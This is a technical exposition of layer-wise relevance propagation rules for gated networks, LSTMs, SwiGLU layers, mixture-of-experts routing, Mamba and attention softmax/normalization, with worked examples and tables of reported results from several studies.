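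One counterexample is enough to prove the violation, and the arithmetic with 2, 3 and 4 provides it. The experiment shows that the effect also appears in a trained model, but a correlation of 0.79 in one small network is little evidence of its size elsewhere. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents regrouping them, so the test has no direct equivalent. You et al. conclude only that standard attention may have the same problem.

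Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but these scores did not agree with leave-one-out scores, which are found by removing pixels. The correlation between the two was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP in the two versions.

### Ways to remove the dependence on order

The simplest remedy is to treat an unbroken chain of multiplications as one operation. The uniform rule for N = 3 then gives each input in the example a relevance of 8, whatever order the network multiplies them in. In linear attention, each output entry is a sum of products of one query entry, one key entry and one value entry, and each of the three would receive a third of the product's relevance.

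This also makes the rule agree with integrated gradients. At a fraction α of the way along the straight line from zero to the input, the derivative with respect to each factor, times that factor's value at the input, is αᴺ⁻¹·f. Integrating from α = 0 to 1 gives f/N.

The remedy works for regrouping but not for every way of rewriting a function. For example, let f = x₁(x₂ + 1) at the input (2, 3), where f = 8. The uniform rule gives 4 to x₁ and 4 to the sum, which passes 3 to x₂ and 1 to the bias. If the network computes x₁x₂ + x₁ instead, the first term gives 3 to each input and the second gives 2 to x₁, so x₁ scores 5 instead of 4 and x₂ still scores 3. The remedy can't remove this difference because neither version contains a chain of multiplications to merge.

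One can also ask whether some rule for two factors gives the same result in every order. Xiong and colleagues prove that, for factors greater than 1, only one continuous rule does so while treating both factors alike:

R(a) = log a/(log a + log b) · R

R(b) = log b/(log a + log b) · R

The rule works because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the share of ab is the sum of the shares of a and b. For 2, 3 and 4, the scores are about 5.2, 8.3 and 10.5 in either order. But the rule is restricted to factors above 1, which excludes gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Extending the formula to g = 0.5 and s = 4 gives scores of −2 and 4. For g = 0.25 and s = 4, the logarithms sum to zero, so the formula divides by zero and is undefined. It also fails for negative signals, which have no real logarithm.

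Signal-take-all solves the problem by giving up equal treatment. If x₃ is the signal and the other two factors are gates, x₃ receives 24 in both orders. Xiong and colleagues prove this for any number of scalar gates along a path, because each multiplication passes the signal's relevance on unchanged. The same holds for linear attention with V as the signal. Where no intermediate value is zero and we use no stabilizer, both orders give the entry V(i,p) the relevance

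Σ_j Σ_r Q(j,r)·K(i,r)·V(i,p) · R(j,p)/O(j,p)

where r runs over the positions in a query or key. The objection of You and colleagues therefore applies to sharing relevance between factors, and not to LRP variants that freeze the attention weights. The price is that queries and keys receive nothing.

Xiong and colleagues needed such a rule for hyperbolic networks, which place data in a curved space that suits tree-like hierarchies. Some of these networks' operations stretch a vector x by a factor that depends only on its length. A half rule passes half of the relevance directly to the coordinates of x and the other half to the stretching factor, from which it is divided among the coordinates in proportion to their squares. The same map can appear as one stretch or as two in a row, depending on how the software represents the space.

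Suppose the squares of two coordinates make up 90% and 10% of the squared length, and both output coordinates have a relevance of 1. The half rule gives 1.4 and 0.6 with one stretch, and 1.6 and 0.4 with two. Signal-take-all gives 1 and 1 in both cases. Xiong and colleagues also consider rules that pass any other fixed proportion of the relevance straight through. Only passing all or none of it gives the same result however the stretches are grouped, and only passing all of it leaves relevance unchanged when the curvature is zero and the stretch has no effect.

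Xiong and colleagues compared the two rules on three classifiers by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability, averaged over different amounts of removal. On MNIST digits, the drop was 0.670 for signal-take-all and 0.562 for the half rule. On recordings from electrodes in the brain, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.313 and 0.310. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, they were 0.637 and 0.588, but removing pixels at random gave 0.664, so that comparison is hard to interpret. When they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the photographs, signal-take-all did much better, with a loss of 0.277 against 0.505 for the half rule.

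These results favour signal-take-all for products in which the stretching factor depends on the same vector as the signal. No input acts only through the factor in such a product, so giving the factor no relevance cannot hide an input in the way the moneybag was hidden. The results do not settle the case of an ordinary gate, where an input can act through the gate alone.

You and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to merge larger blocks of the network before propagating relevance. There is a precedent in image networks, where software often folds a normalization step into the convolution before it. This removes differences between LRP scores that come only from writing the two steps separately. For transformers, You and colleagues suggest treating a whole attention block, including the softmax, as one unit, but they did not work out or test a rule for it. Such a rule would have to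 divide relevance among all the inputs of a complicated nonlinear function, a problem LRP avoids by working in small steps. If the merged block included the entire network, the scores could depend only on the function the network computes, but there would be no internal units left to score.

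## Gated networks: LSTMs, gated feed-forward layers and state-space models

All the sharing rules for a single product conserve relevance, but the choice of rule matters much more when relevance passes through many products in a row, as it often does. It matters most in recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which apply the same gates at every step of a sequence.

### Relevance through an LSTM's memory

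An LSTM keeps its memory in cells. At time step t, a cell updates its value c and produces an output y:

c(t) = f(t)·c(t − 1) + i(t)·z(t)

y(t) = o(t)·tanh(c(t))

Here the new content z(t) is the hyperbolic tangent of a weighted sum of the current input and the previous outputs. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are sigmoids of similar weighted sums.

Arras and colleagues break this computation into three kinds of operation. The weighted sums are linear layers, for which they use the epsilon-rule. The products of a gate and a signal need one of the sharing rules. The update of c is an accumulation of two terms, which receive its relevance in proportion to their values.

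To follow relevance back through time, write p(t) = i(t)·z(t) for the content added at step t, and let R be the relevance of the cell at the last step, T. The accumulation gives p(T) a relevance of p(T)·R/c(T), and gives the old content, f(T)·c(T − 1), the rest. Under signal-take-all, all of the rest goes to c(T − 1), which we can divide in the same way. The content added n steps before the end therefore receives

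f(T) · f(T − 1) · … · f(T − n + 1) · p(T − n) · R/c(T)

These scores add up to R if the cell starts at zero, because c(T) then expands into the sum of each p(t) multiplied by the later forget gates, and this sum cancels the denominator.

With a forget gate of 0.9, only 12% of the content's original value remains in the network's memory after 20 steps. The relevance scores decay by the same factor, as they should, although Arras and colleagues treat this decay as a problem for explaining long sequences. Their derivation does omit some relevance that travels back through earlier outputs, which also affect the new content z.

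The half rule adds a decay that the memory does not have. At every step, it assigns half of the old content's relevance to the forget gate, which divides the score of content from n steps ago by a further 2ⁿ. After ten steps, this divides the score by 1,024, even if the forget gate stays fully open.

For example, if three steps add 4, −1 and 2 to a cell with a forget gate of 0.5, the cell takes the values 4, 1 and 2.5.

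| Rule | p(1) = 4 | p(2) = −1 | p(3) = 2 | Forget gates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Half | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both rules conserve relevance, but only the first row matches what each step contributed to the final value.

### Arithmetic with known answers

In 2019, Arras and colleagues compared the rules on a task simple enough for the correct attribution to be known. Each step of a sequence contains two numbers, one of which is zero. The nonzero number is in the first position at every step except two, where it is in the second. The network has to add the nonzero numbers from those two steps, or subtract the later from the earlier, and ignore the rest.

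One memory cell is enough for these tasks, so each network had 17 trainable parameters. The researchers trained 50 networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and explained their outputs on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. A good method should give the two marked numbers scores proportional to their values and the other steps scores of zero. For subtraction, the correlation between number and score should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

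Arras and colleagues report these averages for subtraction:

| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of absolute relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Half | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Absolute value | 0.012 | −0.230 | 15.1% |
| Proportional | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
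| Leave-one-out | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |

Signal-take-all performed much better than the other LRP rules. The proportional and absolute-value rules did no better at finding the numbers than spreading relevance evenly, which would put about 15% of it on the two number steps out of 13 or 14. On addition, signal-take-all reached correlations above 0.999, while the half rule reached 0.29 and 0.51. The extra halving at every step probably explains much of the half rule's failure, since it shrinks the relevance of early numbers and sends relevance to gates at steps that should receive none.

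Leave-one-out scores were nearly perfect on addition but not on subtraction. Setting a marked number to zero leaves a pair of zeros, which the networks never saw in training, so the change in output may reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the number's contribution.

Gradient × input breaks conservation by doubling relevance at products, but on this task it did almost as well as signal-take-all and beat three rules that satisfy conservation. The test can't detect a uniform doubling, because multiplying all scores by the same factor changes neither the correlations nor the shares. It therefore checks how a method distributes relevance, not whether the scores add up to the output.

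Signal-take-all did worse when the networks had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suggest that larger LSTMs may also use their gates to store the numbers, and this rule gives gates no relevance.

### Deleting words from film reviews

The other experiments used an LSTM that reads film reviews in both directions and sorts them into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It classified 46.3% of reviews correctly, or 82.9% when the only classes were positive and negative.

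In 2017, Arras and colleagues ranked all the words in 2,210 test sentences by their relevance for the class "very positive". With signal-take-all, the top three were "funnier", "charm" and "polished", and the bottom three were "wrong", "n't" and "forgettable". Squared gradients put "broken-down" first and common words such as "into" and "what" at the bottom. The relevance of a negation depended on what followed it. For the class "very negative", "not" had a negative score before "horrible" and a positive one before "good".

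The 2019 study tested all four sharing rules by deleting up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, the researchers deleted the words with the highest scores for the correct class first, which should lower accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they deleted the words with the lowest scores for the correct class first, which should raise accuracy.

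In the first test, signal-take-all was among the best methods, about as good as leave-one-out scores and better than gradient × input. In the second, leave-one-out scores did best, which is unsurprising because they also measure the effect of removing a word. In both tests, the half, proportional and absolute-value rules were barely better than deleting words at random.

Signal-take-all is not the best rule for every LSTM. In the coin game, the half and proportional rules identified the moneybag that signal-take-all had missed. Arras and colleagues had simplified that LSTM to make it easier to explain, fixing the forget gate at 1 and removing the output gate. Its memory update is c(t) = c(t − 1) + p(t). The old content is not multiplied by a gate, so the half rule does not halve its relevance at every step.

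### The gated feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layers of current transformers usually contain a gate too. In the original gated linear unit (GLU), the network computes two weighted sums from a token's vector and multiplies one by the sigmoid of the other. *Prox* (2026) describes a variant called SwiGLU as the most widely adopted in current language models, including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral:

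FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate))·W_down

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, and SiLU(u) = u·σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid. For each entry, the layer computes SiLU(u)·v, where u is the weighted sum in the gate branch and v is the weighted sum in the other branch, called the up branch.

In SwiGLU, the factor SiLU(u) that multiplies v is less like a gate than a sigmoid is. It is close to u when u is large, so it can amplify v, and slightly negative when u is negative, so it can reverse v's sign. The Taylor derivation of signal-take-all requires a gate that never reaches zero, so it covers the original GLU but not SwiGLU, since SiLU(0) = 0.

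Achtibat and colleagues compare two treatments. One extends CP-LRP, a variant from 2022 that freezes attention weights, to these layers by freezing SiLU(u) as well, so that all relevance goes to v. The other, AttnLRP, applies the uniform rule to the product and then the identity rule to the SiLU, so that u and v each receive half. For u = 1 and v = 2, the output is 1.46 and the scores are:

| Method | u | v | Sum |
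|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.86 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
| SiLU(u) frozen | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Uniform rule on SiLU(u) and v | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Uniform rule on u, σ(u) and v | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.46 |

Gradient × input gives more than twice the output, because the product doubles the total and the SiLU adds a further error. The last row splits the SiLU into u and its sigmoid, which makes three factors in all. Two of them depend only on u, so u receives two thirds. AttnLRP's even split therefore depends on treating the SiLU as a single operation.

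LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, applies the same two rules by modifying the gradient. According to LXT's *How does the Input×Gradient Framework work?*, the backward pass replaces the derivative of the SiLU with SiLU(u)/u. This ratio equals σ(u), so the identity rule is the same as freezing the sigmoid inside the SiLU. The user then multiplies the modified gradient by the input. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding the parts of a language model that carry out a task, also uses both rules.

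AttnLRP uses the half rule in gated feed-forward layers, although the rule did badly in standard LSTMs. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that AttnLRP's rule resembles one used earlier for customized LSTMs. Both branches of a gated feed-forward layer also start from the same token's vector, so relevance sent to the gate stays with that token. In an LSTM, by contrast, the forget gate's share goes to a different time step from the content it controls.

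The rules work better for some models with these layers than for others. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists Llama 2 and 3 as supported, but warns that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 both use SwiGLU, so the gated layer alone is unlikely to cause the skew.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

Some language models replace each feed-forward layer with several, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A small linear layer, the router, gives every expert a score. The model keeps the k highest scores, turns them into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted outputs:

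Σᵢ softmax(TopK(W_g·x))ᵢ · FFNᵢ(x)

In a mixture-of-experts layer, each term of the output is a routing weight multiplied by an expert's output. Achtibat and colleagues extend CP-LRP by treating the routing weight as a constant, so the expert receives all the relevance. AttnLRP gives half to the weight and half to the expert. If the expert uses SwiGLU, its half splits again, and each branch receives a quarter of the total. The weight's half passes back through the softmax, which absorbs part of it, and the rest reaches the router. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* provides code for one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7b.

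Neither treatment explains why the model selected these experts over the others. An expert outside the top k has no term in the sum, so it receives no relevance, even if a small change to the input would have put it in the top k.

In an ablation, Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP's rules throughout and replaced them with AttnLRP's, one type of layer at a time. For Llama 2, they measured the area between two perturbation curves, one from removing the least relevant tokens first and the other from removing the most relevant first. A higher value is better, and random scores give about zero. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they measured the proportion of questions for which the highest-scoring token was in the annotated answer.

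| Layers using AttnLRP's rules | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated feed-forward | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Attention, gated feed-forward and routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

On Llama 2, the gated feed-forward layers account for about half of the total improvement. Conservation at the product can't explain this gain, because freezing the gate and splitting the product's relevance equally between the two branches both conserve relevance there. Unlike freezing, the equal split gives the gate branch a share of the relevance.

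Replacing the rule for the routing layers made a large difference for Mixtral, but the measure is weaker because it assumes that the model relies on the annotated answer, which Achtibat and colleagues concede is not entirely accurate. They also replaced the rules in only one order, so the gain credited to each type of layer may depend on which rules they had already replaced.

### State-space models

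Mamba is an alternative to the transformer whose computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas that of standard attention grows with its square. It is a state-space model, which carries a state h from one token to the next:

h(t) = A(t)·h(t − 1) + B(t)·x(t)

y(t) = C(t)·h(t)

The state update in a state-space model has the same form as an LSTM's memory update, with A acting as the forget gate and B as the input gate. In older state-space models, the matrices A, B and C are fixed. Mamba computes them from the input, which lets it retain some tokens and discard others, so it is called a selective model.

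In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) identified three places where gradient × input fails to conserve relevance and repaired each by freezing part of the computation.

The SiLU activation, u·σ(u), is the simplest example of gating. Gradient × input multiplies the relevance passed back through it by 1 + u·(1 − σ(u)). This factor is 1.27 for u = 1 and −0.76 for u = −2, where it reverses the sign of the relevance. Treating σ(u) as a constant makes the factor exactly 1.

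In the state-space recurrence, gradient × input adds extra relevance because A, B and C depend on the input. Freezing them turns each step into a linear layer, and relevance is then conserved:

R(x(t)) + R(h(t − 1)) = R(h(t)) + R(y(t − 1))

The left side is the relevance that the step's two inputs receive, and the right side is the relevance that the new state and the previous output pass down. The proof moves a connection in the diagram so that C depends on the state instead of directly on x, which does not change the model's output. Freezing the matrices applies the signal-take-all rule in matrix form and avoids the repeated halving of relevance that the half rule would cause along the sequence.

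The third problem is a gate at the end of each Mamba block, which multiplies the recurrence's output by a SiLU of another weighted sum. After the first two repairs, gradient × input still doubles relevance at this product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues restore the correct total by freezing half of the product:

y = ½·(a·b) + ½·[a·b]

where a and b are the two factors and the square brackets mark a frozen value. The derivative is half its usual size, so each factor receives half the relevance. MambaLRP thus uses signal-take-all along the sequence and the half rule at the block's gate.

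The relevance of an early token still depends on the product of all the later A matrices, as it does on the forget gates in an LSTM. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used relevance scores to examine how far back in a text a small Mamba model draws on tokens. They prompted it to continue 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens with a summary. The most relevant tokens were mainly among the last few, but some came from much earlier.

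The sum of the input scores was close to the model's output for MambaLRP but far from it for gradient × input. The MambaLRP paper attributes the remaining gap to biases. On ImageNet photographs, the area between the perturbation curves was 4.715 for MambaLRP, 2.548 for a version of LRP that repaired only the normalization layers, and −0.018 for gradient × input, which was no better than random.

They also left out one repair at a time and tried freezing the block's gate instead of using the half rule. The language results are for SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The middle column excludes biases.

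| Version | Conserves relevance | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | Yes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | No | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate repair | No | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen (signal-take-all) | Yes | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the recurrence repair | No | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The repair to the recurrence matters most. Without it, errors can build up at every token, and the scores become nearly useless on ImageNet. The SiLU repair makes little difference, although omitting it also breaks conservation.

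Leaving relevance doubled at the gate gave better scores than freezing the gate, even though freezing conserves relevance. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that conservation makes explanations faithful. A frozen gate passes no relevance back through its own branch, so the explanation omits any evidence that acts through that branch. In these two tests, that omission did more harm than counting the product twice.

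## Softmax and normalization: where conservation breaks

At a gate, gradient × input counts the relevance twice, so halving it restores the total. In transformers, no fixed factor can correct normalization, which removes almost all the relevance that passes through it, or attention, which changes the total by an amount that depends on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) derives both errors exactly and corrects them by treating attention weights and normalization factors as constants, a variant called CP-LRP.

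### What normalization does to relevance

LayerNorm, a common normalization layer, computes

yⱼ = (xⱼ − m)/√(v + ε)

where m and v are the mean and variance of the entries xⱼ, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (It is unrelated to the stabilizer in the epsilon-rule.) The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias, which the rules for linear layers can handle.

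If ε were zero, the function would be homogeneous of degree 0, so by Euler's theorem its gradient × input scores would sum to zero. To find the sum for a positive ε, we multiply all the inputs by c:

yⱼ(cx) = c(xⱼ − m)/√(c²v + ε)

The derivative with respect to c at c = 1 is

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = yⱼ · (1 − v/(v + ε)) = yⱼ · ε/(v + ε)

Multiplying by ∂f/∂yⱼ and adding over all j gives the conservation equation of Ali and colleagues (their Proposition 3.2):

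Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ε/(v + ε) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the relevance survives.

A residual connection can carry relevance around a normalization layer, but in many language models nothing bypasses the final normalization just before the logits. At the input to that layer, the gradient × input scores sum to almost zero regardless of the logit's value. Any larger total at the model's inputs therefore comes from conservation errors in earlier layers.

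Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the input scores with the output for two transformers, one trained on film reviews and one on handwritten digits. For gradient × input, the sums were only weakly related to the outputs, and on the digits the two were almost anticorrelated. After the repairs, the sums followed the outputs closely. The researchers attributed the remaining gaps to biases in the linear layers.

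### Freezing the scaling factor

Conservation can be restored in LayerNorm by treating 1/√(v + ε) as a constant during the backward pass. LayerNorm then only subtracts a mean and multiplies by a constant. Both operations are linear, so the basic rule conserves relevance. The constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of every fraction in the rule.

RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, is a simpler example. It divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries and does not subtract the mean. The conservation equation is the same, with the mean square in place of the variance. For x = (1, 7), the mean square is 25, so the layer divides by 5 and returns 0.2 and 1.4. The table gives the attributions for each output separately, ignoring ε.

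| Output explained | Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₂ = 1.4 | Gradient × input | −0.028 | 0.028 | 0 |
| y₂ = 1.4 | Scaling factor frozen | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| y₂ = 1.4 | Leave-one-out | −0.014 | 1.4 | 1.386 |
| y₁ = 0.2 | Gradient × input | 0.196 | −0.196 | 0 |
| y₁ = 0.2 | Scaling factor frozen | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| y₁ = 0.2 | Leave-one-out | 0.2 | −1.214 | −1.014 |

For y₂, freezing agrees well with leave-one-out, while gradient × input attributes almost nothing to x₂, the entry that produced the output. A small increase in x₂ raises the divisor by nearly the same proportion, so the derivative is tiny.

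In the rows for y₁, the large entry x₂ inflates the divisor and suppresses y₁, which would be 1.414 without it. Gradient × input at least gives x₂ a negative score, but freezing the factor gives x₂ a score of zero and so misses the suppression.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion (their Proposition 3.4). They write the normalization as xⱼ/g(x), with g(x) = √(mean square + ε) for RMSNorm, and expand it around the point where every entry is zero. There g equals √ε, so the derivative with respect to xⱼ is 1/√ε. (Their proof has 1/ε, a slip that does not affect the result.) The derivatives with respect to the other entries contain the factor xⱼ, which is zero at that point. This leaves

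xⱼ/g(x) = xⱼ/√ε + remainder

The first-order part contains only xⱼ, so xⱼ receives all the relevance of yⱼ, whether we drop the remainder or add it to the xⱼ term. This is the identity rule, which we also get by freezing g.

The expansion is a very poor approximation. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the first-order term for x₂ = 7 is 7,000, and the remainder has to bring it down to 1.4. The same steps would yield the identity rule for xⱼ multiplied by any smooth factor that isn't zero at the origin. The derivation places freezing within Deep Taylor decomposition but adds little evidence that freezing is right.

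The scores depend heavily on the reference point. If we expand RMSNorm around the actual input instead, the first-order terms for y₂ are the gradient × input scores, and a constant of 1.4 makes up the rest. Achtibat and colleagues report that a 2021 LRP variant by Elena Voita and others spread this constant equally over the inputs. In the example, x₁ would get 0.672 and x₂ would get 0.728, although x₁ contributes almost nothing to y₂. In a vector with thousands of entries, this rule would spread nearly all the relevance of each output evenly over the whole vector.

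Software can also miss a normalization layer without warning. *HiLRP* describes this for timm, a library of image models, where some normalization classes run their own code, so a rule attached to the general class doesn't apply to them. The relevance of every token then sums to exactly zero in the layers below. The *HiLRP* software stops if any normalization layer runs without its rule.

Looking at a heatmap will not reveal that relevance isn't conserved. In tests on five image models that reduce resolution in stages, relevance either vanished deep in the network or grew several times over when the software used raw gradients for layers without a rule. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects, because relevance can be highest at the right location even when the total is zero.

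### The error in attention is a covariance

For attention, take one head and one token that gathers information from the others. Let uᵢ be the attention logit of token i, which is the matching score that enters the softmax. Let aᵢ be the resulting attention weight and vᵢ the token's value, here a single number. The output is

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Then o = E[v], where E is the average under these probabilities.

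Differentiating the softmax gives

∂o/∂uᵢ = aᵢ(vᵢ − o)

A stronger match with token i raises the output only if that token's value is above the current average. The gradient × input scores of the logits therefore sum to

Σᵢ uᵢaᵢ(vᵢ − o) = E[uv] − E[u]·E[v] = Cov(u, v)

which is the covariance between logits and values under the attention weights.

The values receive aᵢvᵢ each, and these scores already add up to o. Each logit is also a product of a query and a key, so gradient × input passes the logit's full score to both. The total for the head is

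R(values) + R(queries) + R(keys) = o + 2·Cov(u, v)

For a whole layer, we weight each covariance by the derivative of the network's output and add over all tokens j that gather information:

total R below = total R above + 2·Σⱼ Covⱼ(u, v) · ∂f/∂oⱼ

Here v and oⱼ can be vectors, in which case the product also sums over their entries.

Ali and colleagues state this as Proposition 3.1, but with an unnecessary assumption. They require the logits and the values to average to zero under the attention weights, which they say gives a simple equation. The average of the values under these weights is the head's output, so the assumption would restrict the proposition to heads that output zero.

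The general equation in their appendix has two error terms, E[(u − E[u])·v] and E[u·(v − E[v])], in place of 2·Cov(u, v). Each expands to E[uv] − E[u]·E[v], which is Cov(u, v), so the simple equation holds without any centering.

The covariance is rarely zero because the same tokens supply the keys and the values. Ali and colleagues conclude that gradient × input gives some heads too much weight in an explanation and others too little. They restore conservation by freezing the attention weights, which makes the head's output linear in the values. They justify this by analogy with signal-take-all in LSTMs. *Playing the Network Backward* lists a newer method, DAVE, that freezes the normalization statistics as well as the attention weights.

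In code, the repair is one detach call in each attention head and each normalization layer, followed by ordinary gradient × input. The backward pass then has less to compute, so explanations of the film reviews took 0.012 seconds each instead of 0.017.

### AttnLRP's rule for the softmax

AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax instead of stopping there. Achtibat and colleagues expand each attention weight around the actual logits:

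aⱼ = aⱼ(uⱼ − E[u]) + bⱼ

The first part contains the first-order terms, and the constant bⱼ is whatever remains, aⱼ(1 − uⱼ + E[u]). They share the relevance of aⱼ in proportion to these terms and let the constant absorb its part, as a bias does in a linear layer. Adding up what each logit receives gives their rule (Proposition 3.1 in their paper):

R(uᵢ) = uᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

Arras and colleagues showed in 2025 that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as gradient × input applied to the softmax. Software that computes AttnLRP from modified gradients can therefore leave the softmax's gradient unchanged.

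We can check directly whether the rule conserves relevance. Let ρ be the total relevance of the attention weights. Summing the rule over all logits gives

Σᵢ R(uᵢ) = ρ · (average logit weighted by relevance − average logit weighted by attention)

The softmax conserves relevance only if the two averages differ by exactly 1. If relevance is distributed in the same proportions as attention, the averages are equal and no relevance passes through.

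AttnLRP's rule for matrix products, which splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, comes before this step. Together, for an output whose relevance is its own value, the two rules give the whole head a total of

½ · (o + Cov(u, v))

The covariance that causes the error in gradient × input also appears here, along with a factor of ½ that applies even when the covariance is zero.

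### One attention head by every method

Take a head in which queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query is 1, the keys are (2, 0) and the values are (1, 3). The logits are then 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is

0.881 · 1 + 0.119 · 3 = 1.238

which we take as the relevance to be divided.

The head attends mostly to the token with the smaller value, so the covariance is negative. E[uv] and E[u] are both 1.762, and

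Cov(u, v) = 1.762 − 1.762 · 1.238 = −0.420

| Method | v₁ | v₂ | Query | k₁ | k₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.881 | 0.358 | −0.420 | −0.420 | 0 | 0.398 |
| Attention frozen | 0.881 | 0.358 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.238 |
| AttnLRP | 0.440 | 0.179 | −0.105 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.409 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.881 | 0.358 | −0.762 | −0.762 | 0 | −0.285 |

Gradient × input attributes the whole output to the values and then adds the covariance twice, which leaves 0.398. Freezing the attention weights removes both covariance terms, so the attribution scores sum to the output.

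AttnLRP first assigns half of the output, 0.619, to the values and the other half to the attention weights. The softmax passes a score of −0.210 to the first logit, which the uniform rule divides between the query and the first key. The second logit is zero, so it gets nothing. The softmax receives 0.619 and passes on −0.210, so its constant term absorbs the difference, 0.829. The input scores add up to 0.409, about a third of the output.

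Setting either the query or the first key to zero would make the attention weights equal and raise the output to 2, so each has a leave-one-out score of −0.762. AttnLRP's scores for them have the right sign but are much too small in magnitude. Frozen attention gives them no score, although its scores for the two values exactly match the leave-one-out scores.

### Should the softmax absorb relevance?

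Ali and colleagues treat conservation as an axiom that every component should satisfy, so a rule that loses relevance needs replacing.

Achtibat and colleagues accept this for functions that return zero when their inputs are zero, such as matrix products and normalization. But the softmax returns weights of 1/N when all N logits are zero. They regard this output as a built-in bias that should absorb relevance because no logit caused it.

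The attention head in the worked example partly supports them. It would output 2 if both logits were zero, and the actual logits lower this to 1.238. The uniform rule sends 0.619 to the attention weights, so a strictly conserving rule must then pass a positive total to the logits, even though they lower the output.

Achtibat and colleagues discuss three ways to enforce conservation through the softmax. One can spread the constant equally over the logits, leave it out and divide by the sum of the first-order terms, or use the identity rule, which gives each logit the relevance of its own attention weight. In the example, they give these scores:

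| Treatment of the softmax | u₁ = 2 | u₂ = 0 | Absorbed | Sum of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant absorbs its part (AttnLRP) | −0.210 | 0 | 0.829 | −0.210 |
| Constant spread equally | 0.205 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.619 |
| Constant left out | 0.619 | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |
| Identity rule | 0.440 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.619 |

All three conserving treatments give the first logit a positive score, although raising it would lower the output. Leaving out the constant reverses the sign because the first-order terms for the second attention weight sum to −0.210, but the weight is positive.

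Spreading the constant and using the identity rule cause a worse problem one step further down, because both give relevance to the second logit, whose value is zero. The epsilon-rule can then turn this relevance into huge scores of opposite sign, as with a bias spread over a zero-valued input. Logits close to zero have a similar effect, and the errors multiply from layer to layer.

Achtibat and colleagues showed the effect on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They gave it part of the Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, asked how high the 1922 expedition had climbed, and explained the first digit after "8," in its answer. With AttnLRP and with frozen attention, the scores lay between −4 and 4. When they spread the constant or used the identity rule, the scores ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

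Scores of that size defeat the purpose of conserving relevance. The researchers computed them in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 10¹⁵, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about four trillion apart, so no sum of such scores could recover an ordinary logit.

This is a strong argument against forcing relevance through the softmax, but it doesn't apply to the method of Ali and colleagues. Their method conserves relevance by sending none of it into the softmax, and its scores stayed small.

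### Where the built-in bias argument falls short

AttnLRP gives a poor explanation when the logits are zero, which is the case the argument for a built-in bias starts from. If both logits in the example are zero, the head averages the values and returns 2. An average is linear, so it divides naturally into 0.5 for the first value and 1.5 for the second. Frozen attention gives these scores, and so does gradient × input, because the covariance is zero. AttnLRP gives 0.25 and 0.75, and the softmax absorbs the remaining 1.

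The relevance is lost because the uniform rule has already assigned half of it to the attention weights. An attention weight that stays at its default of 1/N acts like an ordinary weight, and LRP assigns no relevance to ordinary weights. So even if no logit caused the default weights, the values arguably should have received this relevance.

You et al. also criticize the softmax rule's treatment of default attention, but for a different reason. They argue that when the logits are uniform, LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that had no effect. This is not true when the logits are zero, because the rule multiplies each logit's score by the logit itself and so assigns them no relevance.

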